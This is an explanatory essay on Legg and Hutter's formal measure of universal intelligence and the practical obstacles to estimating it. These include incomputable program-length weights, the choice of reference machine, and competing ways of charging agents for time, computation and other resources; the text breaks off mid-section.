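# Why intelligence is hard to estimate in practice, even with a formal measure of decision-making competence

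## What the formal measure says, and what an estimate of it requires

AI researchers usually formalise intelligence as competence at choosing actions that achieve goals. The best-known formula of this kind, universal intelligence, assigns one number to any system that takes in information and acts on it, so a person, a rat and a chess program all fall on the same scale. The number is exactly defined, but no procedure can compute it, and approximating it for a real system requires choices that the formula leaves open.

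The measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. The definitions all described an individual who interacts with an environment, has a goal in it, and does not fully know it in advance. From this they drew an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as one of the closest things researchers have to an agreed definition that covers both humans and non-humans.

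### Agents, environments and reward

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next action. The mathematics represents the agent only by its policy, so π stands for both.

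Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. The expected value of a strategy is its average winnings over all the ways the coins could fall, weighted by their probabilities, which is 50 cents a round for always guessing one head and 25 cents for always guessing two.

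Now suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the policy that was best for fair coins earns half as much as the best policy for these coins. A player who keeps count of the results and switches policy accordingly does well in both games. A fixed policy can match or beat an agent that learns in a single environment, which is why the definition includes many environments.

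The reward also conveys the goal to the agent. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a dog or an arbitrary machine, so the agent has to learn from the rewards what to do, much as an animal learns from a trainer's treats.

Which of two agents has earned more reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles on 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 the second leads, by 936 to about 900. Discounting, the usual remedy, shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per round, but someone has to choose the factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure without such a parameter. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if the first round pays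 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Each environment then determines how much early success counts relative to late success. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), always lies between 0 and 1.

### Program length as a weight

In the formula, "a wide range of environments" means every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, subject to the cap on reward. These environments can include chance events such as the toss of a fair coin, because the program only has to calculate the probability of each outcome, not predict which one will occur. There are infinitely many such environments, and equal positive weights on all of them would add up to infinity, so some have to count more than others.

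Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight in the average. They base this on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, which intelligence tests already rely on. The simplest continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but on an intelligence test 58 would be wrong. Legg and Hutter reason that the measure should reward correct use of the razor on average, and that this weighting makes it do so.

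Simplicity can be measured by program length. A program is a string of bits, and a universal computer is a machine that can run any program. An evaluator chooses one universal computer as the reference machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on that machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be shortened much. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a counting argument showing that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) extends the idea to environments, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ.

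Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, and the formula is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π, and Σ sums over every environment μ in the set. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which is 1/4 for an environment with a 2-bit program and 1/1,024 for one with a 10-bit program. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward introduced earlier. On the reference machine, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and some give none.

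An environment's weight depends on its complexity rather than its difficulty. An environment with a complex program gets a low weight even if it gives the maximum reward for every action, so that every agent gets a perfect score.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments. They reject giving simpler environments more weight, because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that those environments are more likely to be the true ones. The objection is fair, since a rule of reasoning does not by itself justify a probability distribution over worlds. But anyone who wants a single number from the infinite sum still needs unequal weights.

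AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, attains the maximum Υ. It starts with all computable environments as possibilities, gives each the weight 2^(−K(μ)), revises the weights as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ is an expected reward under those same starting weights, so AIXI maximises the quantity that Υ defines. This result depends on the two sets of weights matching, since Leike proves that an AIXI with badly chosen weights can score close to the minimum.

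*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by the theory's founders, Legg and Hutter, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. But for extrapolating the capabilities of actual systems, it points to scaling laws and to methods for combining results from different benchmarks.

### Two agents in three environments

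Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and poorly in the other two. Agent B does moderately well in the simplest and well in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | A's contribution | B's expected reward | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
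| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.9 | 0.028125 |
| Total | | 0.40625 | | about 0.256 | | about 0.266 |

B leads by a little under 0.01. A plain average of the three rewards would put B far ahead, at 0.77 against 0.43, but the first environment carries more than 60% of the weight. Neither agent does better in every environment, so which one ranks higher depends on the weights.

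Small changes can reverse that order. Suppose the evaluator has not found the 3-bit program for the second environment and uses a 4-bit one instead. That environment's weight falls from 0.125 to 0.0625, and A leads with a total of 0.244 to B's 0.209. Or suppose the list of environments is longer, as it is in the real formula. The first three carry 0.41 of a total weight of at most 1, which leaves up to 0.59 for the rest. If the rest carried the full 0.59, an average advantage for A of 0.016 across them would cancel B's original lead.

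### Why nobody can finish the calculation

Even a careful evaluator may work with a 4-bit program where a 3-bit one exists, because no general procedure finds shortest programs. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program calculates K for any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. The second program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, say a few thousand, and about 20 more to write down the number one million. So a program of a few thousand bits prints a string that, by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The assumption must therefore be false. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) relates the argument to Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the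 smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words can define", which itself has only twelve words.

K can still be approximated from above. Any program that produces the object gives an upper bound on K, and a search that keeps trying programs can lower that bound. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that such a search reaches the true value in the limit, but with no guarantee about when it has come close. A shorter program may still be running, and nobody can decide in general whether it will ever stop. No similar search can keep raising a lower bound. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* gives a theorem of Kolmogorov's that no computable function that grows without limit stays below K. A weight based on a known program is therefore either right or too low, and the evaluator usually cannot tell which. The ranking of agents would survive if all the weights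 were too low by the same factor, but nothing guarantees that they are.

Even if an evaluator knew K exactly, the sum would be infinite, because there is no upper limit on the complexity of an environment. Each long program counts for little, but there are many of them. Each V(π, μ) is also an average over every course an endless interaction could take. An evaluator has to derive it mathematically, if the agent is simple enough, or estimate it from repeated trials.

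Very simple agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that acts at random with one that keeps a table of what followed each action and usually repeats whichever brought the most reward. The second scores higher because it exploits at least some regularity in almost every environment. An agent that keeps the same kind of table over the last two rounds scores higher still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the simple table-keeper because it gets almost no reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight. These cases are clear-cut, but Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually hard to compare. They say only that humans should do well in extremely simple environments, and suggest that in complex ones a brain specialised for human senses might not score so far above some learning algorithms.

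### A definition, a test and a score

Legg and Hutter insist that Υ is a definition, not a practical test, and they defend this distinction by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can fully check for that, so in practice people run a set of tests, each for one kind of regularity. If those tests became the definition, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore keep the definition as strong as possible and leave improvement to the tests.

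A test that approximates Υ consists of a finite list of environments, a computable stand-in for K, a number of rounds and a rule for combining the results. Legg and Hutter sketch a test that draws its environments at random. Two tests based on the formula can rank the same agents differently, as happened with A and B when the program changed from 3 bits to 4.

An evaluator ends up with one agent's score on one day, which depends partly on luck. In ten rounds of the coin game with fair coins and a dollar at stake each time, always guessing one has an expected value of $5, yet about one run in six brings in $3 or less. Luck can also favour the worse choice. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who hands over a $10 note for every "yes" but, without warning, shoots anybody who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and live. The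 full sum gives such accidents their proper weight because it includes all environments and all the ways each could go, but they can distort the score on a short test.

The agent may also change between sittings. If a test presents its environments in a predictable order, an agent can learn the order, so the evaluator has to restore the agent to its starting state after each environment. This is easy with a program but impossible with a person, so someone who takes the test twice is in effect a different agent the second time.

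This matters most when a result looks wrong, such as when an agent that seems capable scores badly. Repeating the test will show whether the low score was due to chance, and a second test with other environments may show that the first test was flawed. More testing will not reveal a flaw in the definition.

### Reward counts, computation does not

Υ depends on the agent's actions and the rewards that follow, but not on the time, memory and energy used to choose those actions. An agent that needs a second per move and one that needs a century get the same score if they make the same moves. Leike gives an extreme example. AIXI is not computable, but a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to its score by storing AIXI's actions for a large enough number of initial steps in a look-up table and acting arbitrarily afterwards. Nobody could fill in this table, although it exists as a mathematical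 object.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of the measure. They call such limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The definition need not mention limits that are an unavoidable part of reality, and if limits are avoidable, it would be odd to deny intelligence to a machine that did without them. They add that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests by describing a machine that converses by looking up stored answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that a machine that solves a huge range of problems has what they are trying to define, however absurdly inefficient it is. They do regard intelligence per unit of computation as worth pursuing as a separate quantity. The formula already penalises one kind of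 waste, slow learning, because the agent cannot recover rewards it misses while it works out its environment.

This is a coherent position on what the word should mean, but it is little help to somebody running a test, because every real test ends and every real agent has limited resources. The same program may choose differently with a minute per move than with a day per move. The two settings then yield two policies and two values of Υ, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

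### The decisions that remain

Anybody who wants a number for a real agent has to settle the following, and the earlier choices constrain the later ones.

1. What the agent may spend on a task in time, computation, memory or money, and whether heavier spending should lower its score, as it does in resource-charged measures.
2. Which environments to include and how much each should count. This covers the choice of reference machine, on which the weights depend.
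3. What the agent is trying to achieve. The formula assumes that it pursues the reward, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the same restriction in AIXI, which represents only agents that maximise an external reward signal. A cat that is not hungry may score badly in a test that pays in food.
4. How many environments to draw, how long to run each one, and how much error to tolerate in the result.
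5. What to use as test items when randomly generated programs are impractical or make no sense to the agent.
6. How much effort to put into getting the agent's best performance, by way of instructions, practice, tools and repeated attempts.
7. What scale to report the results on. A raw total such as 0.266 means little to anybody who does not know which environments went into it.
8. Whether to report one number at all. A and B come out almost level in the example, and a reader who saw only the totals would not learn that A is far better in one environment and far worse in two.

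## Charging the agent for the resources it uses

If an evaluator sets no limit on the resources an agent may use, exhaustive search gets the highest score. It takes no insight, because the agent just tries every possibility and keeps the best. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits and a secret inside worth $1 million. A machine that tries a million combinations a second opens it within 13 days. With 80 digits, the same machine could need 38 billion years. It gets the secret in both cases, so a measure that records only the outcome gives both the same score.

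Suppose somebody sells the first 20 digits of the 40. About a million combinations remain, which the machine can try in a second, and most people would pay well for that. The usual calculation in decision theory assigns the digits no value because they don't change the agent's beliefs about the secret. Halpern and colleagues account for their value by making computation part of the decision.

Exhaustive search also appears in the theory behind universal intelligence. At every step, AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, searches all programs up to a fixed length and running time for the one expected to earn the most reward. With a length limit of only 100 bits, that could mean more than 10³⁰ candidates per step. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes this approach as brute force and completely infeasible in practice.

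Perhaps the environment already penalizes an agent for the resources it uses. In an online discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that a program with a year to live that spends the year searching achieves nothing and so scores nothing. The reply was that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then score differently from ten years of it, so someone has to state the time limit. Both sides could accept a score for a particular combination of code, hardware and available power, but an algorithm considered apart from any machine has no such score.

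### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure an agent's achievement by how small a target it hits. An evaluator ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it reached. Optimization power is then

log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

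Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent reaches the 8th best. Eight outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, counting that one, and 1,024 ÷ 8 = 128 = 2⁷, so its optimization power is 7 bits. Optimization power rises by one bit each time the number of outcomes at least as good halves. The best outcome would give 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit and the worst 0.

Ranks make it easier to compare agents that want different things, because rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five doesn't change what it wants, so average utility can't serve as a common scale.

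The number of bits depends on what the evaluator counts as a possible outcome. Adding another 1,024 outcomes, all worse than the one reached, raises the same achievement from 7 bits to 8. Where outcomes form a continuum, the evaluator has to choose a weighting for how likely each region would be without any optimization. One reader objected in a comment on the original essay that the figure seemed to reflect the size of the problem space more than anything else, and that it ignored the number of trials.

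The number of trials matters because an agent can also score bits by guessing blindly. The best of a thousand random picks typically ranks in about the top thousandth, which is worth 10 bits. The best of a million is worth about 20 bits, so doubling the score takes a thousand times as many picks. Wealth has a similar effect, as another reader noted, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals.

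Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide optimization power by the resources used, and he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He soon called the division "handwaving". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion on the same task. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he thinks the second is probably better designed. A comparison with random guessing supports his view. Guessing one candidate per operation would also get about 40 bits from a trillion operations, so the first mind may be doing no better than chance. Doubling the number of guesses would add only one bit, and reaching 80 bits would take about 10²⁴ guesses.

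### Hanson's objection, and the size of a target

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and proposed a production function instead. This is a formula that gives output as a function of several inputs, as a harvest depends on land, labour and fertiliser. An agent's output would depend on its time, memory, data and design, and an evaluator could ask how much each adds while the others stay fixed. An extra hour may double a program's score if it has plenty of memory but be useless if it has little, and dividing by a single total hides this difference. Hanson also recognised that his proposal leaves much work to do, since someone must group very different tasks and inputs into a few categories and decide which inputs count as the agent's intelligence.

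Yudkowsky replied that many of the inputs and outputs have no common unit. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing, so the number of files is a poor measure of output. Market prices would supply a unit, but using them leaves the valuation to whoever sets the prices, and they can't be used to judge how intelligent a whole economy is. The agent's own trade-offs don't help much either, because if it would give up two units of processing for one of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the agent may be half as good at using its processor. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Hanson's objection therefore still applies to any single ratio, although nobody in the exchange produced a production function that an evaluator could use.

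Another objection is that bits measure how small a target is, not how hard it is to hit. A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits as output. In one, the digits must all be the same, so only two strings qualify and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a music file that sounds like a nice song. Many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

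Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once. He said it would be the harder of the two for a searcher that learns only whether each attempt passes or fails. He would measure ease of search by how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the task. Toby's example still holds, because an evaluator measuring an agent's capability cares about the difficulty that remains once the agent has read the instructions.

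A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* made the same point by comparing subtraction, or finding the number that must be added to x to give z, with finding the true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Subtraction is trivial, but nobody knows a fast general method for the logical problem. An evaluator can set up the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then both solutions score the same number of bits. Dividing by resources makes the comparison worse, because the logical problem takes far more computation and so a pocket calculator gets the higher ratio. Bits per operation can at best compare agents on the same task.

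### A ratio, a budget or a curve

Even on one task, how we charge agents for resources can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose agent H scores 0.1 after 0.001 seconds, and agent T scores 0.9 after 10 seconds. Each makes one attempt and scores nothing until it has finished.

| Way of charging | H | T | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score per second | 100 | 0.09 | H |
| Budget of 1 second | 0.1 | 0 | H |
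| Budget of 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.9 | T |
| Price of 0.01 per second | about 0.1 | 0.8 | T |
| Price of 0.1 per second | about 0.1 | −0.1 | H |

H leads on the ratio by a factor of more than 1,000, and it would still lead if its score fell to 0.001. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, call this ratio seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. Such an agent can raise its ratio without understanding the task, by acting at random and extremely fast. Its reward is tiny, but dividing it by an even tinier time produces a large number.

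The best-known formal measure of this kind is the one that Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It averages an agent's success over environments and goals, weighted by how much each matters to the evaluator, and evaluates each goal over a suitable stretch of time. It also adds up all the resources the agent consumes into one number, Q. For a single goal in a single environment, the contribution is

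V × Σ (probability of using Q units) ÷ Q

where V is the expected achievement and the sum runs over all the amounts the agent might use. This makes room for agents that spend more on some attempts than on others.

The formula can reward giving up. Suppose an agent always works for 100 units and always succeeds. Its V is 1, so its contribution is 1/100, or 0.01. A second agent gives up half the time after 1 unit and otherwise works for 100 and succeeds. Its V is 0.5, and the sum is 0.5/1 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, so its contribution is about 0.25. The second agent scores about 25 times as high despite failing half the time, because the formula averages achievement and resource use separately, which lets short, failed attempts raise the score. Dividing total achievement by total resources used would remove this fault, but a hyperactive agent could still exploit the new formula.

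Goertzel also mentions the alternative of keeping time, memory and energy as separate objectives next to achievement. One agent then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. H and T are incomparable under this rule, which is accurate but gives no ranking.

Schaul and colleagues prefer a fixed budget. In their test the agent gets a total time T for a game and decides when to switch from learning to evaluation. It can't switch back. Rewards during learning don't count, and the game restarts at the switch so that an agent can't switch just before a success it sees coming. The score is the average over completed games in the evaluation phase. A sum would again favour hyperactive agents, which could fit in more games. An agent that reasons without learning can skip the first phase, while one that improves by trial and error can spend nearly all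 its time there, and both are scored on the same scale.

They would also rather let the game run while the agent thinks, so that the penalty for slow play depends on the game. A slow decision may lose a shooting game but do no harm in a puzzle.

A budget protects against H's trick only if the evaluator also decides how to score repeated attempts. H could try 10,000 times in 10 seconds. If its score of 0.1 means that it earns a tenth of the available points on every attempt, its average stays at 0.1. But if it means a 10% chance of solving the task, and one success in any number of independent attempts earns full credit, H can match T by making 22 attempts in 0.022 seconds, which gives it a 90% chance of success.

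An evaluator can subtract points for the resources an agent uses instead of cutting it off, as in the last two rows of the table. Halpern and colleagues ask an agent to decide whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer earns 10 points and passing earns 1, but a program that takes more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, loses 10. A correct answer that comes too late is therefore worth 0, less than passing at once. The best program may be one that tries a quick method and passes if this fails. A very fast agent gains little from this kind of scoring, because the deduction can't fall below zero. The evaluator does have to choose how many points to deduct per second, and in the example T wins when that number is below about 0.08 and H wins when it is above.

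Charging an agent for resources can also make sensible behaviour look stupid. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that must guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, from a series of unreliable signals, and is charged for each signal it reads. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, the charge is 0.03, and a correct guess earns 1. After the charge, the agent earns 0.67 on average if it reads one signal, 0.694 if it follows the majority of three, and 0.687 if it follows the majority of five. Reading three is the best of these options, and the agent then ignores every later signal. An observer who assumes there is no charge will think the agent clings to first impressions.

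Each of these methods requires the evaluator to choose a budget or a price. Plotting score against budget avoids that choice. H's curve rises to 0.1 after 0.001 seconds and stays there, and T's stays at 0 for 10 seconds and then jumps to 0.9. Anyone with a deadline can read off the better agent. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, that agent scores higher at any budget, which is the partial ordering that Yudkowsky fell back on. Legg and Hutter describe an unpublished definition of this kind by W. D. Smith, in which intelligence is an agent's cumulative score as a function of time. They objected to Smith's restriction to problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, because an agent that could solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent, but this objection doesn't apply to the curve itself.

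Turning the curve back into one number requires weights for the budgets. Schaul and colleagues give half the tests a starting budget, a quarter of them twice that, an eighth four times that, and so on. The evaluator still has to choose the starting budget, and that choice can change which agent scores higher. H beats T by 0.1 to 0.056 if the starting budget is 1 second, but T beats H by 0.1125 to 0.1 if it is 2 seconds.

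### The best program for a given machine

All these methods compare agents with each other. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the best its machine could do. They start from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. No agent achieves this in a non-trivial environment, because computing the best action takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find the action that was right when it began to think, so a chess program could meet it even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move.

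Letting the agent choose how much to think takes computation too, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the original problem. They therefore move the choice from the agent to its designer. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better overall in the same environment. It needn't make the best possible choice on every occasion, and it may include a crude rule for when to stop thinking. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility.

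This standard separates the quality of a program from the power of its hardware, as Yudkowsky's ratio was meant to do for his two minds. An evaluator could report an agent's score as a fraction of the best score possible on its machine, but for most real machines nobody knows the best score, so the fraction can't be calculated. It would also measure something narrower than intelligence, because a pocket calculator running the best program its chip allows may still score lower than a supercomputer running a careless one.

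### The choice of resource and computability

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, includes resource use in the reward. Legg and Hutter's formula takes the reward in each environment as given, so someone has to choose what to reward. In McCane's preprint, the reward follows from the environment and a resource function, which specifies what to economise on, such as program length, execution time or energy. Each resource yields its own version of the reward. McCane then describes an agent by two numbers, competence and learning efficiency. Competence is how well the agent does relative to an ideal with access to an oracle, a hypothetical source of information the agent lacks. Learning efficiency is how quickly that competence improves with experience.

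The preprint also claims to prove that a computer can calculate intervention complexity in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but that no procedure can calculate it if the resource is program length and no oracle is available. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The contrast is plausible, because a computer can find the fewest steps out of a known maze by working outwards from the entrance, whereas finding the shortest program raises the same difficulty as calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

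Somebody has to choose which resource to measure, although McCane presents the framework as needing no normative input from outside. Ease of calculation is a poor guide to that choice. Actions are easy to count, for example, but an agent that thinks for a century between two moves has used only two of them, so the count omits the computation that made exhaustive search a problem.

### What to count for a real agent

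For a program running alone on one computer, the obvious resource to measure is thinking time. Schaul and colleagues suggest counting processor instructions instead of seconds, so that a faster chip doesn't improve the score. This works for programs, but nobody can count the instructions in a person's head. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which studies agents with a limited budget of work, counts reading observations, selecting computations, using or storing their results, and updating beliefs. Some of this work is useful only later, such as building something that supports the agent's future decisions. Charging for each task separately would count all of that work against the task during which the agent did it.

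Training raises the same problem on a larger scale. Leike's look-up table, which stores AIXI's actions in advance, needs almost no computation when it acts. A measure that penalizes only thinking time would rate it as highly intelligent, because it would ignore the computation used to fill the table. Yudkowsky notes that building Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Halpern and colleagues let the difficulty of finding a program count against it.

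If an agent is charged for its training, the result depends on how many tasks the training is spread over. Suppose a system costs $100 million to train and $1 to run on each task. The same system then costs $100,001 per task over 1,000 tasks, but $1.10 per task over a billion. For people and animals, there is also the question of whether to charge for evolution. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* puts the resources evolution had at 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and claims that human engineers with the same resources would far outdo biology. That comparison charges natural selection, as the designer. Charging each person for the same 3.85 billion years would add the same amount to everyone's total, so it wouldn't help determine who is more intelligent.

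Tools shift some of the resource use outside the agent. Someone who buys a phone benefits from its engineers' intelligence without having it, and an AI system that calls a search engine or a mathematics program does much the same. The evaluator can ban tools, or allow them and count their use against the agent, but the two tests measure different agents. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up proposed counting something as a resource if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. By that test, the hours an agent spends reading a reference book count as a resource, but a book it can consult any number of times does not.

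Energy and money are practical measures of resource use because they apply to both people and machines. Energy is a physical quantity, but it leaves out the cost of the equipment and of the designers' work. Money can cover all of these, but the score then changes whenever electricity or computing gets cheaper. This is fine for an employer choosing between a person and a program, who wants to know what it costs to get the job done. It is a serious problem for a claim about intelligence, because an agent could overtake another after a price cut without having changed. A score used to support such a claim should be reported with a budget in physical units.

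Suppose an AI model attempts 100 mathematics problems. It solves 3 within a fixed budget and 8 in total after further attempts beyond that budget. To compare it with another model, a reader would need to use the fixed-budget figure and check that the other model had the same budget. The higher figure shows that the model can solve more of the problems, but a reader can't use it to compare models without also knowing what resources the extra attempts used.

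## Choosing the environments and their weights

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe how a reference machine resembling Lisp and one resembling Prolog would favour different agents. Lisp is built around lists, so environments that can be described compactly with lists have short programs and large weights on the Lisp-like machine. Prolog is built around logical rules, so the Prolog-like machine gives large weights to environments with a rule structure. An agent that handles lists well and rules badly would score higher with the Lisp-like machine.

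In the earlier example, the shortest programs for the three environments were 2, 3 and 5 bits long, and agent B led agent A by 0.266 to 0.256. On another reference machine, they might be 2, 5 and 5 bits long. The second environment's weight would then fall from 0.125 to 0.03125, and A would lead by about 0.238 to 0.181, even though each agent's behaviour and its reward in each environment are unchanged. Both sets of lengths are correct for their own machines.

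A earns 0.4 more than B in the first environment, and B earns 0.7 more than A in each of the others. A therefore leads whenever the first environment carries more than 7/11 of the total weight, or about 64%. That environment's share is 62% on the original machine and 80% on the new one, so B leads on the original machine and A leads on the new one.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

Legg and Hutter describe Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the reference machine. They rely on the invariance theorem, which holds because any universal machine can simulate any other, given a suitable translating program. If the translator is 100 bits long, any object with an n-bit program on the old machine has a program of at most n + 100 bits on the new one, made up of the translator followed by the old program. The extra 100 bits hardly matter for a random string of a trillion bits.

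Extra bits of program length matter a great deal in the formula for universal intelligence, which turns differences in length into ratios between weights. An extra 100 bits divides an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The ranking would stay the same if every program grew by exactly 100 bits, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on the growth, so one program may grow by 100 bits and another by none. In the example, 2 bits were enough to reverse the order. Hibbard (2008) also points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that on any machine a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. Most of these environments have short programs, for which a fixed number of extra bits makes the most difference.

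The theorem is more useful for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that when a predictor uses these weights to forecast a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. The predictor sees the right answer after every forecast, so the data eventually outweigh bad starting weights. But an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes. If its starting weights make a door look dangerous, it may never open the door and never learn that it was safe. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

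### Too much weight on one environment, or equal weight on all

Hibbard shows how far an evaluator can bias the measure while still using a universal machine. Suppose the evaluator wants one environment to dominate. They can define a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs that environment, which gives it a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program consists of eleven 0s followed by a program for an ordinary machine. The 0s divide the weights by 2,048, so all other environments have a total weight below 0.0005. An agent's score is then half its reward in the favoured environment, to within 0.0005.

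If that environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue scores well above the simple table-keeper that Legg and Hutter rank above it. The machine can still run every program, and the translator from the ordinary machine is only 11 bits long, so the invariance theorem holds with a small constant.

At the opposite extreme, Hibbard also considers environments with a finite number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all optimisation methods do equally well on average over all finite problems.

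Giving every environment equal weight can make learning useless. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possibilities: both buttons give 1, neither does, only the left one does, or only the right one does. If all four have equal weight, either button gives 1/2 on average. In the next round, the environment is in a new state with the same four possibilities, and each is equally likely whichever one held in the first round. So nothing the agent saw in the first round helps it predict the second.

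Leike and Hutter get the same tie in another way, for a measure that counts only the first m rounds. Every program on their machine starts with m bits, one per round, that specify whether to swap the agent's action for the other available one before it reaches the environment. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's actions don't affect its average score.

The measure can therefore distinguish between agents only if the weights are unequal. Hibbard concludes that the weights must favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future, without letting any single environment determine the result.

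### The dogmatic prior

A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with before it has observed anything. Leike and Hutter construct a prior they call dogmatic, because it makes AIXI stick to any computable policy they choose, even a foolish one such as doing nothing.

They begin with an environment that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments, as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. Once the agent takes any other action, it gets a reward of 0 forever.

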